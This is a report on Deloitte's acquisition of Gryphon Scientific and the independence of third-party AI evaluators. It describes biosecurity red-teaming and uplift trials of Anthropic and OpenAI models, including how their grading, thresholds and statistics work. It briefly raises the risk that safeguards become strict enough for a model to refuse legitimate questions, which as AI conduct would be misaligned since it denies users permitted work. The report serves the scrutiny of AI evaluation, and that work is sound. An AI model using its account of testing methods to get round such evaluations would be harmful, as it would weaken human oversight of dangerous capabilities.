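# Deloitte's acquisition of Gryphon Scientific and the independence of outside AI evaluators

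## Gryphon Scientific, Deloitte and the terms of the sale

On 29 April 2024 Deloitte Consulting LLP, a US subsidiary of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte LLP, announced that it had bought substantially all the assets of Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland. Gryphon specialised in biosecurity, the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse of dangerous biological materials and knowledge. Most of its known clients were US government agencies, but since February 2023 it had also worked for AI companies, and had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their capacity to help someone cause biological harm. Neither side published a price. AI developers pay outside specialists to test their models, and the sale is relevant to how independent those specialists are and how many of them there are.

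This report uses several terms from that line of work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the AI developer that tests its models or judges test results. In red-teaming, experts probe a model to find out what harmful help it can give. Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande (2023), told a US Senate forum on AI risk in *Written Statement* that Anthropic first approached Gryphon for red-teaming. An uplift trial is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model. A rubric is the written marking scheme graders use to score an answer, though Casagrande used the word for a list of test questions. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.

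### Gryphon before the sale

Casagrande, a biologist with a doctorate from MIT, founded the firm in 2005. He had worked in Iraq as a United Nations biological weapons inspector from December 2002 to March 2003, taking part in more than 50 inspections and running the UN's biological analysis laboratory there, according to a speaker's profile titled *Rocco Casagrande*.

Most public information about Gryphon's business concerns its government contracts. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* used federal spending data to put the company's unclassified prime contract obligations at about $5.5 million over the twelve months before the sale, nearly all of it from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense. Obligations are money an agency has committed, and prime contracts are those a company holds directly with the agency. The figure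 gives only a sense of scale because it excludes subcontracts, classified work and any payments from private clients, including AI developers.

Most of Gryphon's work was the kind an agency orders when it has a technical question and too few staff to answer it. Deloitte describes some of the projects on a web page about the purchase. For the workplace safety institute of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Gryphon's staff screened nearly 200,000 publication titles on COVID-19 between June 2020 and October 2021 and wrote more than 2,600 summaries. They also surveyed clinical laboratories across the United States for the CDC on their readiness to help with testing in an emergency. For the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, they built a tool to predict how an outbreak would spread from country to country. The State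 Department paid for cybersecurity training at high-containment laboratories in Africa and Southeast Asia. A staff biography, USCC's *Mark Kazmierczak, PhD*, also lists work that supported purchasing for the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of drugs and medical supplies.

Gryphon's clients also included the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which in May 2020 recommended $2 million over three years for research into laboratory safety, according to its *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research*. A study for Open Philanthropy estimated that private companies and nonprofits carry out about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, with less oversight than government or university laboratories face.

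Gryphon came to AI late, but its AI work grew quickly. In October 2023 its chief scientific officer, Margaret Rush, pitched the company to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (2023). She listed three leading developers of language models as partners in Gryphon's work on biological misuse, alongside the US government and the government of another G7 country. Gryphon was also among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

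### The gain-of-function study

In one government job, a client with a stake in the answer paid Gryphon for an independent judgement on a disputed risk. Gryphon was later in much the same position with AI developers.

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make a virus more harmful or more easily transmitted. In October 2014 the White House announced a pause in federal funding for such experiments on certain respiratory viruses while officials worked out a policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, then commissioned Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits. A working group's draft report for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016), a federal advisory body, calls this work an "independent assessment".

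NIH paid for the study but did not write its terms alone. The board advised on the design and issued a framework in May 2015, which NIH used to oversee Gryphon, the contractor. According to the minutes of the NSABB (2016) meeting, Gryphon presented its analysis to the board in January 2016, at a public stage of the process, while the funding pause was still in force.

The study took eight months. In his slides for that meeting, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) divided it into three tasks, each with its own way of collecting and analysing data. Gryphon estimated the risk of laboratory accidents quantitatively and biosecurity risk, meaning the risk from deliberate acts, semi-quantitatively. It assessed the benefits separately. *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, Pandora Report's archive of the company's reports, lists four components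 because it splits the biosecurity task into attacks on a laboratory and misuse of information.

Gryphon's whole assessment was comparative, designed to measure how risk changes when a laboratory works on modified strains instead of unmodified ones. An uplift trial similarly measures how much something new adds to an existing baseline. Both approaches have a known weakness. A comparative result alone is not enough to decide whether to permit something, because a ratio can be large when the underlying risk is tiny, or modest when that risk is already intolerable.

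The study did not settle the argument. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Lynn Klotz (2015), a fellow of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that critics had less than a month to comment on a thousand-page report before the January meeting. Klotz thought it nearly impossible for anyone to follow the analysis in detail in that time and confined himself to the chapter on accidents. His complaint about the schedule is fair, but he had the chapter, including Gryphon's numbers, and could work through them. Nobody outside could do the same with Gryphon's early work for AI developers. Casagrande's Senate statement offered only a high-level summary of "what can be shared publicly" about that work.

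### What Deloitte bought

The deal was an asset purchase, in which the buyer takes agreed contracts, property and staff rather than the company's shares. The old company keeps whatever is left, often as little more than a shell, whereas a company whose shares are sold carries on under its new owner with its contracts and debts in place. Employees take new jobs with the buyer. Contracts may need the other party's consent before they can move, and a US agency has to agree formally before it will recognise the buyer in the seller's place. The phrase "substantially all of the assets" suggests that Deloitte meant to take over more or less the whole business, but it does not establish that every client moved to Deloitte.

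In the announcement, Deloitte (2024) described the people joining it as scientists, programmers, and policy and planning professionals. Beth Meagher, who leads Deloitte's US federal health sector, referred to "Gryphon's leadership and key professionals", which leaves open whether every employee moved. Jason Salzetti, who heads Deloitte's government and public services division, which includes the federal health practice, also welcomed the new staff.

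The stated purpose of the acquisition fits that destination. Meagher talked about what Deloitte could now offer federal agencies, and Salzetti talked about helping clients with biosafety threats. Casagrande, by then Gryphon's executive chairman, talked about public health and the life sciences. The announcement lists biosecurity, laboratory safety, data science and emergency preparedness as areas that Gryphon would strengthen.

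Deloitte mentioned AI repeatedly, but mostly as a tool for health agencies. The two teams were to develop AI applications through Deloitte's Federal Health AI Accelerator. Deloitte described Gryphon as "at the forefront" of AI safety, especially in understanding how AI changes biological and chemical threats. It also mentioned clients in the "commercial sector" but named no AI developers. Deloitte's later web page similarly credits Gryphon with having "pioneered AI safety", but none of the past projects it describes involved testing a model.

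The simplest reading is that Deloitte wanted a federal health and biosecurity contractor, and that the AI testing was a promising extra. If Deloitte had bought Gryphon mainly to enter the market for model evaluation, it probably would have said more about that work and not placed the team in its federal health practice. Press releases are weak evidence of motive, though, and confidentiality clauses could explain why they don't mention the AI companies.

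### The notice about attest clients

Deloitte warned in small print at the end of the announcement that certain services "may not be available to attest clients" under the rules of public accounting. An attest client is a company whose accounts the firm audits, and the firm therefore may not sell it certain other services.

Such rules protect investors and lenders, who rely on the auditor's opinion of a company's accounts. An auditor that also earns large consulting fees from the company has a reason not to upset it, and an auditor whose colleagues designed the company's systems has to review its own firm's work. US rules therefore forbid auditors from keeping an audit client's books, for example, or acting as its management. The restrictions also apply to Deloitte Consulting LLP because it shares a parent with Deloitte's audit practice.

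The sentence is standard wording and doesn't refer to AI. Deloitte used it word for word when it bought a disease surveillance business from a company called End Point. But it was new for Gryphon's staff, because Gryphon had no audit clients as an independent consultancy. After the sale, the services they could offer an AI developer depended partly on whether Deloitte audited that developer.

The attest rules protect Deloitte's audits, so the notice does not promise that Deloitte's testers are independent of the companies whose models they test. Deloitte could sell an AI developer a great deal of consulting, resell its products, and also evaluate its models for biological risk. The attest rules would not restrict this combination as long as Deloitte did not audit that developer.

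It is unclear whether they restrict Deloitte's dealings with OpenAI. The 2024 accounts of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, name Deloitte Ireland LLP as independent auditor. Deloitte Ireland and Deloitte Consulting LLP are separate firms in the Deloitte network. The Irish accounts do not show who audits the OpenAI group. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Who is OpenAI's Auditor?*, OpenAI declined to comment when the Financial Times asked in November 2025, and a person close to the company would say only that one of the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did the audit. Corporate groups often use one network for many of their subsidiaries, so the Irish appointment makes Deloitte somewhat more likely than the other three to be the group's auditor, but this is only a guess. Even if Deloitte is the auditor, the notice does not specify whether testing a model for biological risk is a service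 that auditors are barred from selling.

### What stayed private, and where the staff went

The price never became public. Edwards (2024), reporting for a government contracting news site the day after the announcement, wrote of an "undisclosed sum", and Washington Technology also found no terms. Deloitte did not give a headcount either. Its web page lists 21 people who worked on Gryphon's past projects, which indicates the size of the team but not how many took jobs at Deloitte.

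More importantly, Deloitte has never disclosed whether Gryphon's contracts with AI developers transferred, lapsed or were replaced, or whether the developers had any say. Rush had listed three developers as partners six months before the sale. Deloitte has since worked on Anthropic's Claude models, so at least one of these relationships continued in some form after the sale.

Casagrande, who had led Gryphon's early AI work, was still at Deloitte and publicly associated with that work more than a year and a half after the sale. CES's *Rocco Casagrande*, a speaker page for the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, lists him as managing director for health security at Deloitte and credits him with developing methods for the safety of frontier AI models. It also lists him for a Deloitte-sponsored session on Wednesday 7 January, a date that fits the 2026 show.

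Less is documented about other staff. Audrey Cerles, a senior analyst who had been at Gryphon since 2013, became a senior consultant at Deloitte Consulting in April 2024, according to The Org's *Audrey Cerles*. Deloitte also identifies Dan Greene, who worked on the study of private-sector laboratories, as a member of its staff. It lists Rush among the staff of the COVID-19 projects but gives no current post for her.

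Gryphon's name now appears mainly in references to the former company. Pandora Report's archive describes the company as continuing its work "as part of Deloitte Consulting LLP" and directs questions about the old reports to Casagrande at Deloitte. Deloitte's page lists the projects under the heading "Our work as Gryphon Scientific". Greene is identified as working at Deloitte, "formerly Gryphon".

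## How Gryphon tested AI models for biological risk

Public accounts describe three parts of Gryphon's AI safety work: red-teaming for Anthropic, an uplift trial with OpenAI, and sets of test questions, one of which OpenAI was still using in September 2026. Gryphon supplied the biological expertise each time, but its control over the grading, analysis and published results varied a good deal.

### Red-teaming for Anthropic

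Gryphon wrote several dozen questions for Anthropic about the knowledge someone would need at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. According to Casagrande, the staff who did this work had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Gryphon therefore asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Being accurate at least sometimes is an easy standard to meet, because a model with only a 20% chance of being right on any one attempt has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten. That may be enough for a user who can recognise the right answer, but a novice who can't tell good answers from fabricated ones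 gets much less out of the same model.

Gryphon also worked with the developers to test versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. The test used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but thousands are enough to compare two versions with some confidence. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found a low risk a year earlier, and that models that could truly help an attacker might exist a year later. Extrapolating from the trend was reasonable, but he gave no scores and did not explain how the simulation worked.

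Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reports a red-teaming project that involved more than 150 hours of work over six months with "top biosecurity experts", whom it does not name. We infer that these experts included Gryphon's staff, because Gryphon started working with AI developers that February and the findings also fit. Other specialists may also have taken part.

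Anthropic found that its models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed information at an expert level, though not often in most areas. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought the models' advantage over the internet alone was probably small but growing fairly fast, and worried that the risk could become real within two or three years. It also reported that changes to training reduced harmful answers and that automated filters made it harder to get several dangerous pieces of information in a row.

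Anthropic provided access to the model, and Gryphon designed the questions. Casagrande wrote as if his team had also judged the answers, but he did not describe how it scored them or whether anyone checked the scores. The questions and scores are secret, for good reasons, so outsiders have to trust either the developer or the contractor it hired.

Besides testing Anthropic's models, Gryphon advised the company on safeguards. It held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the kinds of misuse that were most important to prevent, so that Anthropic could train its models not to help with them.

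Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming of this kind can't show whether a model is more useful than a search engine or a library. To find out, the research organisation RAND ran a small study with Gryphon's help. Several teams with similar experience and training planned a biological attack on paper. Some had a leading language model, and the rest had only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side of the attack significantly better, but the scientific parts of their plans were not significantly different.

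Casagrande called the finding preliminary because so few teams took part. He offered two explanations for the lack of a scientific advantage. The models may have made too many mistakes to support a long chain of technical steps, or the researchers, many of them new to language models, may have used them poorly. The second problem could shrink without any improvement in the models, because users can learn to write better prompts. He said the lack of a large enough experiment was a major shortcoming of the work so far.

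### The GPT-4 trial

OpenAI published a larger experiment eight weeks after the Senate forum. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift trial with 100 people. Fifty were experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet and their existing knowledge. The other half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4.

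Gryphon wrote five research tasks, one for each of five stages in creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Every participant attempted all five, in random order.

Graders marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, using rubrics that Gryphon had also written. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. A participant who missed an early step earned no accuracy marks for later ones, because the later steps would have failed without it. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

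A Gryphon virologist who had assessed biological threats for more than ten years graded the answers first. A second outside expert confirmed the marks, and OpenAI then checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4. This strengthens the trial because a grader who expected the model to help might otherwise have marked its users more generously.

Gryphon trained the participants in confidentiality and the handling of sensitive research. Its own institutional review board, which protects research participants, conducted the ethics review. OpenAI supplied the models and published the study. Casagrande is one of its thirteen authors, and the acknowledgements include Gryphon's Audrey Cerles. OpenAI does not credit Gryphon with any of the statistical analysis.

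On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty, and called the overall uplift "at most" mild.

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. That standard becomes too lenient when they test many things at once. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes fifty comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the fifty tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

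OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all fifty tests, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05 to be significant. The correction protects well against false positives, but it also makes real effects easy to miss, especially with only about 25 people in each group.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore not corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction is appropriate when searching fifty comparisons for a positive result, but total accuracy is an obvious choice of main outcome, and a trial that had named it in advance would not have needed the correction. OpenAI also argued that ordinary statistical methods suit this kind of test badly, because they are designed to avoid false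 alarms, and a missed danger may do much more harm.

The result is best read as weak evidence that GPT-4 helped the experts somewhat, not as evidence that it had no effect. OpenAI, whose own model was being tested, chose between these two readings, though it did disclose the less reassuring calculation.

The larger gain among experts could come from the version of GPT-4 they used, so it doesn't establish that experts benefit more than students. The experts used a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also warned that its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

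OpenAI contrasted its findings with a 2024 report by Mouton and colleagues, which it said had concluded that language models did not yet increase access to information. That report is probably the published version of the RAND study, although Casagrande had reported a significant advantage in operational planning. OpenAI thought its research version of GPT-4, larger sample, and different tasks and scoring might explain why it saw more of an effect.

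A later trial dealt with the problem of the two versions. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard model or a research version that did not refuse. OpenAI again designed the questions and rubrics with Gryphon. Deloitte had owned Gryphon's business for more than three months when the card came out.

### The questions that outlived the firm

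Trials with people are expensive, and each one exposes more participants to sensitive information, so OpenAI also used Gryphon's expertise in tests that don't need human participants. In its December 2024 system card for o1, a model trained to reason before answering, OpenAI (2024) reported results on three sets of questions made with Gryphon or with experts Gryphon had found.

One set of questions required long written answers covering the same five stages as the GPT-4 trial. Gryphon and OpenAI designed the questions and rubrics together, but an OpenAI model graded the answers. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric and the grader in response. Versions of o1 without safety measures did well on four of the stages and poorly on the first, which concerns ideas and planning.

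Another set used multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn from colleagues or at the laboratory bench and rarely write down. Gryphon also recruited virologists and molecular biologists, and OpenAI wrote 50 open-ended questions based on problems they had met in their careers. The o1 models beat GPT-4o on the open-ended questions by at least 11 percentage points.

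People already disagreed about what such scores could prove. OpenAI (2024) had published an earlier o1 card on 12 September 2024, when it released a preview of the model. The company argued that the preview could not meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills. Part of its evidence came from multiple-choice tests, including Gryphon's.

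An outside critic objected that such a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Gryphon's questions might have met the first condition, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI and Gryphon had published no examples. The second condition was the bigger problem, because there was no way to tell whether the preview's score was a failure without knowing how well human experts did, which OpenAI had not reported. An expert might score well short of 100%, because difficult multiple-choice tests tend to contain flawed questions.

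The December card included the missing comparison with experts. The median expert scored 57%. The experts' consensus score, apparently based on their most common answer to each question, was 80%. All the models beat the median, but none beat the consensus. This supports the critic, because a model that outscores the typical expert has not clearly failed. It doesn't prove that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

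OpenAI was still using the questions in April 2025, when it gave both the long-form and multiple-choice sets to its o3 and o4-mini models (OpenAI, 2025). It considered the long-form test close to saturation, the point at which models do too well for a test to be informative. No model beat the 80% consensus score on the multiple-choice questions.

A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 no longer included the long-form set among its biological tests, but it did include the multiple-choice set. GPT-5.5 Pro answered 49 of that set's 60 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than the expert consensus. With so few questions, a difference of a few percentage points between models means very little.

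Refusals make the recent scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports a top score of 84.1% among the new models, counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 63.33% for Astra without that adjustment and 90% with it, a difference equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions. A model may refuse a question that it could not have answered anyway, so its actual knowledge lies somewhere between the two figures. OpenAI now thinks the test may be saturated and is considering retiring it.

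OpenAI's use of the results has also changed. In 2024 it treated them as evidence that a model was not yet dangerous in a novice's hands. GPT-5.6 scored above OpenAI's warning thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI thought two of those tests might be saturated, and applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. This is a sounder use of an imperfect test, because if the questions are too easy, the likely result is unnecessary caution, whereas the earlier approach risked missing a real danger.

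By 2026 OpenAI was running and scoring the test, choosing the threshold and publishing the results itself. It has never published the questions, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good. OpenAI still credits Gryphon by its old name in the cards, so Gryphon probably wrote its share of the questions before the sale. Deloitte acquired a team that could write new questions, but the purchase made little practical difference to this test, because OpenAI already had the existing questions and could run the test without Gryphon.

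The early results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that also evaluates models, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Astra did less well at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, scoring 41.36% compared with 54% for an expert at the 80th percentile.

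## Independence, tested on Deloitte's work for Anthropic

Deloitte's best-documented AI testing since it acquired Gryphon was for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Deloitte helped with four of the tests for biological risk. Anthropic credits Deloitte, not Gryphon, but Gryphon's team probably did the work, since it closely resembled what Gryphon did before the acquisition. By then Deloitte was also Anthropic's business partner and sold products that ran on Claude.

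### Four senses of independence

Calling an evaluator independent can mean that the developer does not pay it, that the two have no other business with each other, that the evaluator decides what to test and when, or that it can publish its findings without permission. Evaluators often meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a nonprofit funded by donations may be able to test only what a developer lets it see, while a paid contractor may be free to choose its own methods.

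*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for all four. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a research institute for AI verification and evaluation. The paper allows a developer to pay its auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings, and they want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. They also want auditors to keep consulting strictly apart from auditing, choose their own metrics, and widen an inquiry if something unexpected turns up. They want the public to get a report in a standard format, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

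Some of this comes from AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's launch event listed speakers from SecureBio, RAND, AVERI and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, which would get more business if developers adopted its proposals. But they also list accounting firms among the possible auditors and suggest that large professional services firms team up with specialists, which is roughly the combination Deloitte got by buying Gryphon.

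The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, asks for less. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims, supplement a developer's expertise and add "methodological independence". An evaluator could do all of that even if the developer paid it, bought from it and wrote up the results.

Brundage's paper offers a standard for judging Deloitte's work, but it came out eight months after the Opus 4 card, so neither company had agreed to follow it.

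### What Deloitte did

Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as bioweapons.

For the uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside companies, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans.

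| Test | Deloitte's part | Result for Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Graded the plans | Uplift ratio of 2.53 | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant extra risk |
| Red-teaming | Probed the models for three days | Substantially increased risk at some stages | None; Deloitte wrote a report |
| Knowledge questions | Wrote all 33 | Beat experts on 17 | Matching or beating experts on 27 |
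| Two long-form tasks | Helped develop them, with SecureBio and Signature Science | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules out the danger; above 0.8 suggests it is real |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 did no better on the knowledge questions than older Claude models, two of which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic gave this reassuring result little weight because it thought human grading made the scores unreliable. That was sensible, but people presumably graded the uplift trial too, so the same concern would apply to its scores.

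### How much the grading mattered

The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.52. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores. The highest ratio Anthropic considered acceptable was 2.8. Opus 4 would have reached that limit if the control group's plans had been marked 2.5 percentage points lower, at 22.5%, and the other group's score had stayed the same. With the control score unchanged, the group with Opus 4 would have needed to score seven points higher, at 70%.

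A grader could produce such a shift while treating both groups alike. If Deloitte had marked everybody four points lower, the scores would have been 21% and 59%, and the ratio 2.81. If it had marked everybody four points higher, the ratio would have been 2.31. How much credit a grader gives for easy steps, which nearly everyone gets right, can therefore change the ratio.

Deloitte changed its rubric between rounds of testing. Under the new version, the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53. Re-scoring the old trial was right, because otherwise Anthropic would have been comparing scores from two different rubrics. But Anthropic doesn't give the original ratio alongside the new one or describe what changed, so a reader of the Opus 4 card can't tell how much of a ratio comes from the rubric. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Deloitte's graders knew which participants had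 used Claude. The human graders in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial didn't know which participants had used the model.

Chance was a bigger problem than grading. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points but doesn't explain in its account of the trial what that range represents. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the range is about 1.7 to 3.6. Either way, the trial could not establish whether Opus 4's true ratio was above or below 2.8, however carefully Deloitte marked the plans.

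No model could have reached the higher threshold, a ratio of 5, because with a control score of 25%, even a perfect score with Claude would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", presumably the difference between the two scores, but that difference could not have exceeded 0.75. The trial could therefore help to rule out the danger, but could not have confirmed it by Anthropic's own criteria.

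Although 2.53 was on the acceptable side of the threshold, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections. People using that model scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score. The control score would have had to fall to 15% for the ratio to reach 2.8. A ten-point grading error is much less likely than the 2.5-point error that would have brought Opus 4 to that ratio. The main weakness in the evidence on Sonnet 4 was unrelated to Deloitte, because participants used an earlier development version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

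### Who decided what to test

Anthropic ran the trial and set the thresholds. One internal team wrote up the evidence and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then chose the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues envisage a lead auditor that coordinates outside specialists and takes responsibility for the conclusions. Deloitte's role resembled a specialist's, but Anthropic kept the lead role. However, Anthropic shares its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers, including thresholds and results it considers too sensitive to publish, so Deloitte probably knew much more than the public about the basis for the decision.

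The developer's control over timing became clearer three months later. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4.1, explains that the company's policy requires a full round of tests only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. That means either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training resources that also counts efficiency gains) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It ran automated tests voluntarily, but it was not obliged to hold another uplift trial or bring back outside red-teamers.

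This decision was reasonable because Opus 4.1 kept the ASL-3 safeguards, so another trial of whether it needed them would have changed little. But Anthropic both wrote the conditions and judged whether the model met them. If Anthropic had been wrong, a contractor that tests when asked could not have insisted on a new trial.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Deloitte and Anthropic were business partners well before the Opus 4 tests. Under the original alliance, Deloitte expected to train more than 15,000 people on Claude and build products with it for business and government clients, according to Enterprise AI World's *Deloitte and Anthropic Form Alliance to Help Enterprises Across Industries*. The executives quoted there worked for Deloitte Consulting LLP, the subsidiary that bought Gryphon. ITPro's *Deloitte signs up Anthropic in AI enterprise deal* dates the relationship to 2024.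 That November, Deloitte (2024) launched software developed with Anthropic and Salesforce for regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. It also launched a product for finance chiefs that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose uplift Deloitte's graders re-scored.

The largest deal came five months after the Opus 4 card. On 6 October, the companies announced a wider alliance in Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025). They planned to certify 15,000 Deloitte professionals on Claude and to develop more products for regulated industries. Anthropic called the deal its largest business deployment so far. The companies may already have been discussing it in the spring, but nothing public shows that they were, so the case for a conflict of interest in May 2025 has to rest mainly on the earlier alliance.

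The argument that this alliance undermines Deloitte's testing has four premises:

1. Deloitte has more to gain from business built on Claude than from testing Claude.
2. An unfavourable test result would put some of that business at risk.
3. This could influence the people at Deloitte who do the testing.
4. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

If all four are true, a reassuring result from Deloitte is weaker evidence than the same result from an evaluator with no such ties. This holds even if no one acted dishonestly, because graders make many close calls and a slight lean in one direction would be enough to skew the result.

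Deloitte almost certainly has more to gain from selling Claude-based services than from evaluation work. Neither company has published the fees for either kind of work, but training thousands of consultants to sell and install a product is a much bigger commitment than grading about 30 plans.

It is less clear that bad results would hurt this business. When Deloitte's red-teamers reported higher risk from Opus 4, Anthropic released the model anyway, with more safeguards. Deloitte markets Claude to banks and hospitals partly on trust, so visible caution may even help sales. Sales could suffer, however, if a finding delayed a release or if safeguards were so strict that Claude refused legitimate questions from Deloitte's life sciences clients.

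No public evidence shows whether the alliance has influenced the testers. Deloitte put Gryphon's staff in its federal health practice, but this gives them only limited separation from the alliance, because government and healthcare were among the markets for Claude from the start. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict boundary between the two kinds of work. Neither the October announcement nor Anthropic's account of the trial mentions one. The rules on attest clients don't apply here, since they cover only Deloitte's audits.

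Outsiders would struggle to spot a bias in the grading because they can't see the plans or the rubric. Anthropic could have spotted one more easily, because several of its other red-teaming partners told it that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. A much less concerning verdict from Deloitte would have stood out.

The best evidence against capture, meaning that a developer's money has bent an evaluator's judgement, is that Deloitte's red-teamers found substantially increased risk at some stages. That finding supported a decision that made more work for Anthropic, and a captured evaluator would have been more likely to find that little had changed. Still, this is only one case and not a very demanding test, because other evidence supported the same decision and Anthropic was already inclined to be cautious. The finding on Sonnet 4 would be a better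 place to look for bias, because Deloitte's red-teamers reported some improvement but not enough to increase harm, and Anthropic kept the lighter safeguards. The trial supported that finding by a wide margin, so the red-teamers were probably right. The alliance probably did not change either decision in May 2025.

### Whether a larger firm is safer

A defender of the purchase could reply that Gryphon was more vulnerable than Deloitte, because a small consultancy may not survive losing a big client, while losing a testing contract would hardly affect Deloitte. Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They add that an AI auditor could stay below such a limit more easily if it also had other kinds of work.

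Gryphon could have reached that limit quickly. Its direct federal contracts came to about $5.5 million in the year before the sale. If those contracts had been its only other income, a developer paying Gryphon a little over $600,000 would have supplied 10% of the total. The amounts developers paid are not public.

The reply is correct about testing fees, but it leaves out the alliance. Most of what Deloitte stands to earn from Claude comes from the banks, hospitals and agencies that hire it to install the model, not from Anthropic. A limit on fees from one client would not count that money, so Deloitte could pass the test easily and still have a large stake in Claude's success. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, has the same gap. It suggests that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which would loosen the link between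 an evaluator's fee and any particular developer, but Deloitte would still be selling Claude.

Deloitte's size does help its independence in another way, because its interests are spread across rival developers. In April, Deloitte (2026) set up a practice for Google's AI products for businesses. If Claude lost customers, Deloitte could sell those customers something else. Anthropic also depends on Deloitte and would not want to lose its largest business customer over an unwelcome test result.

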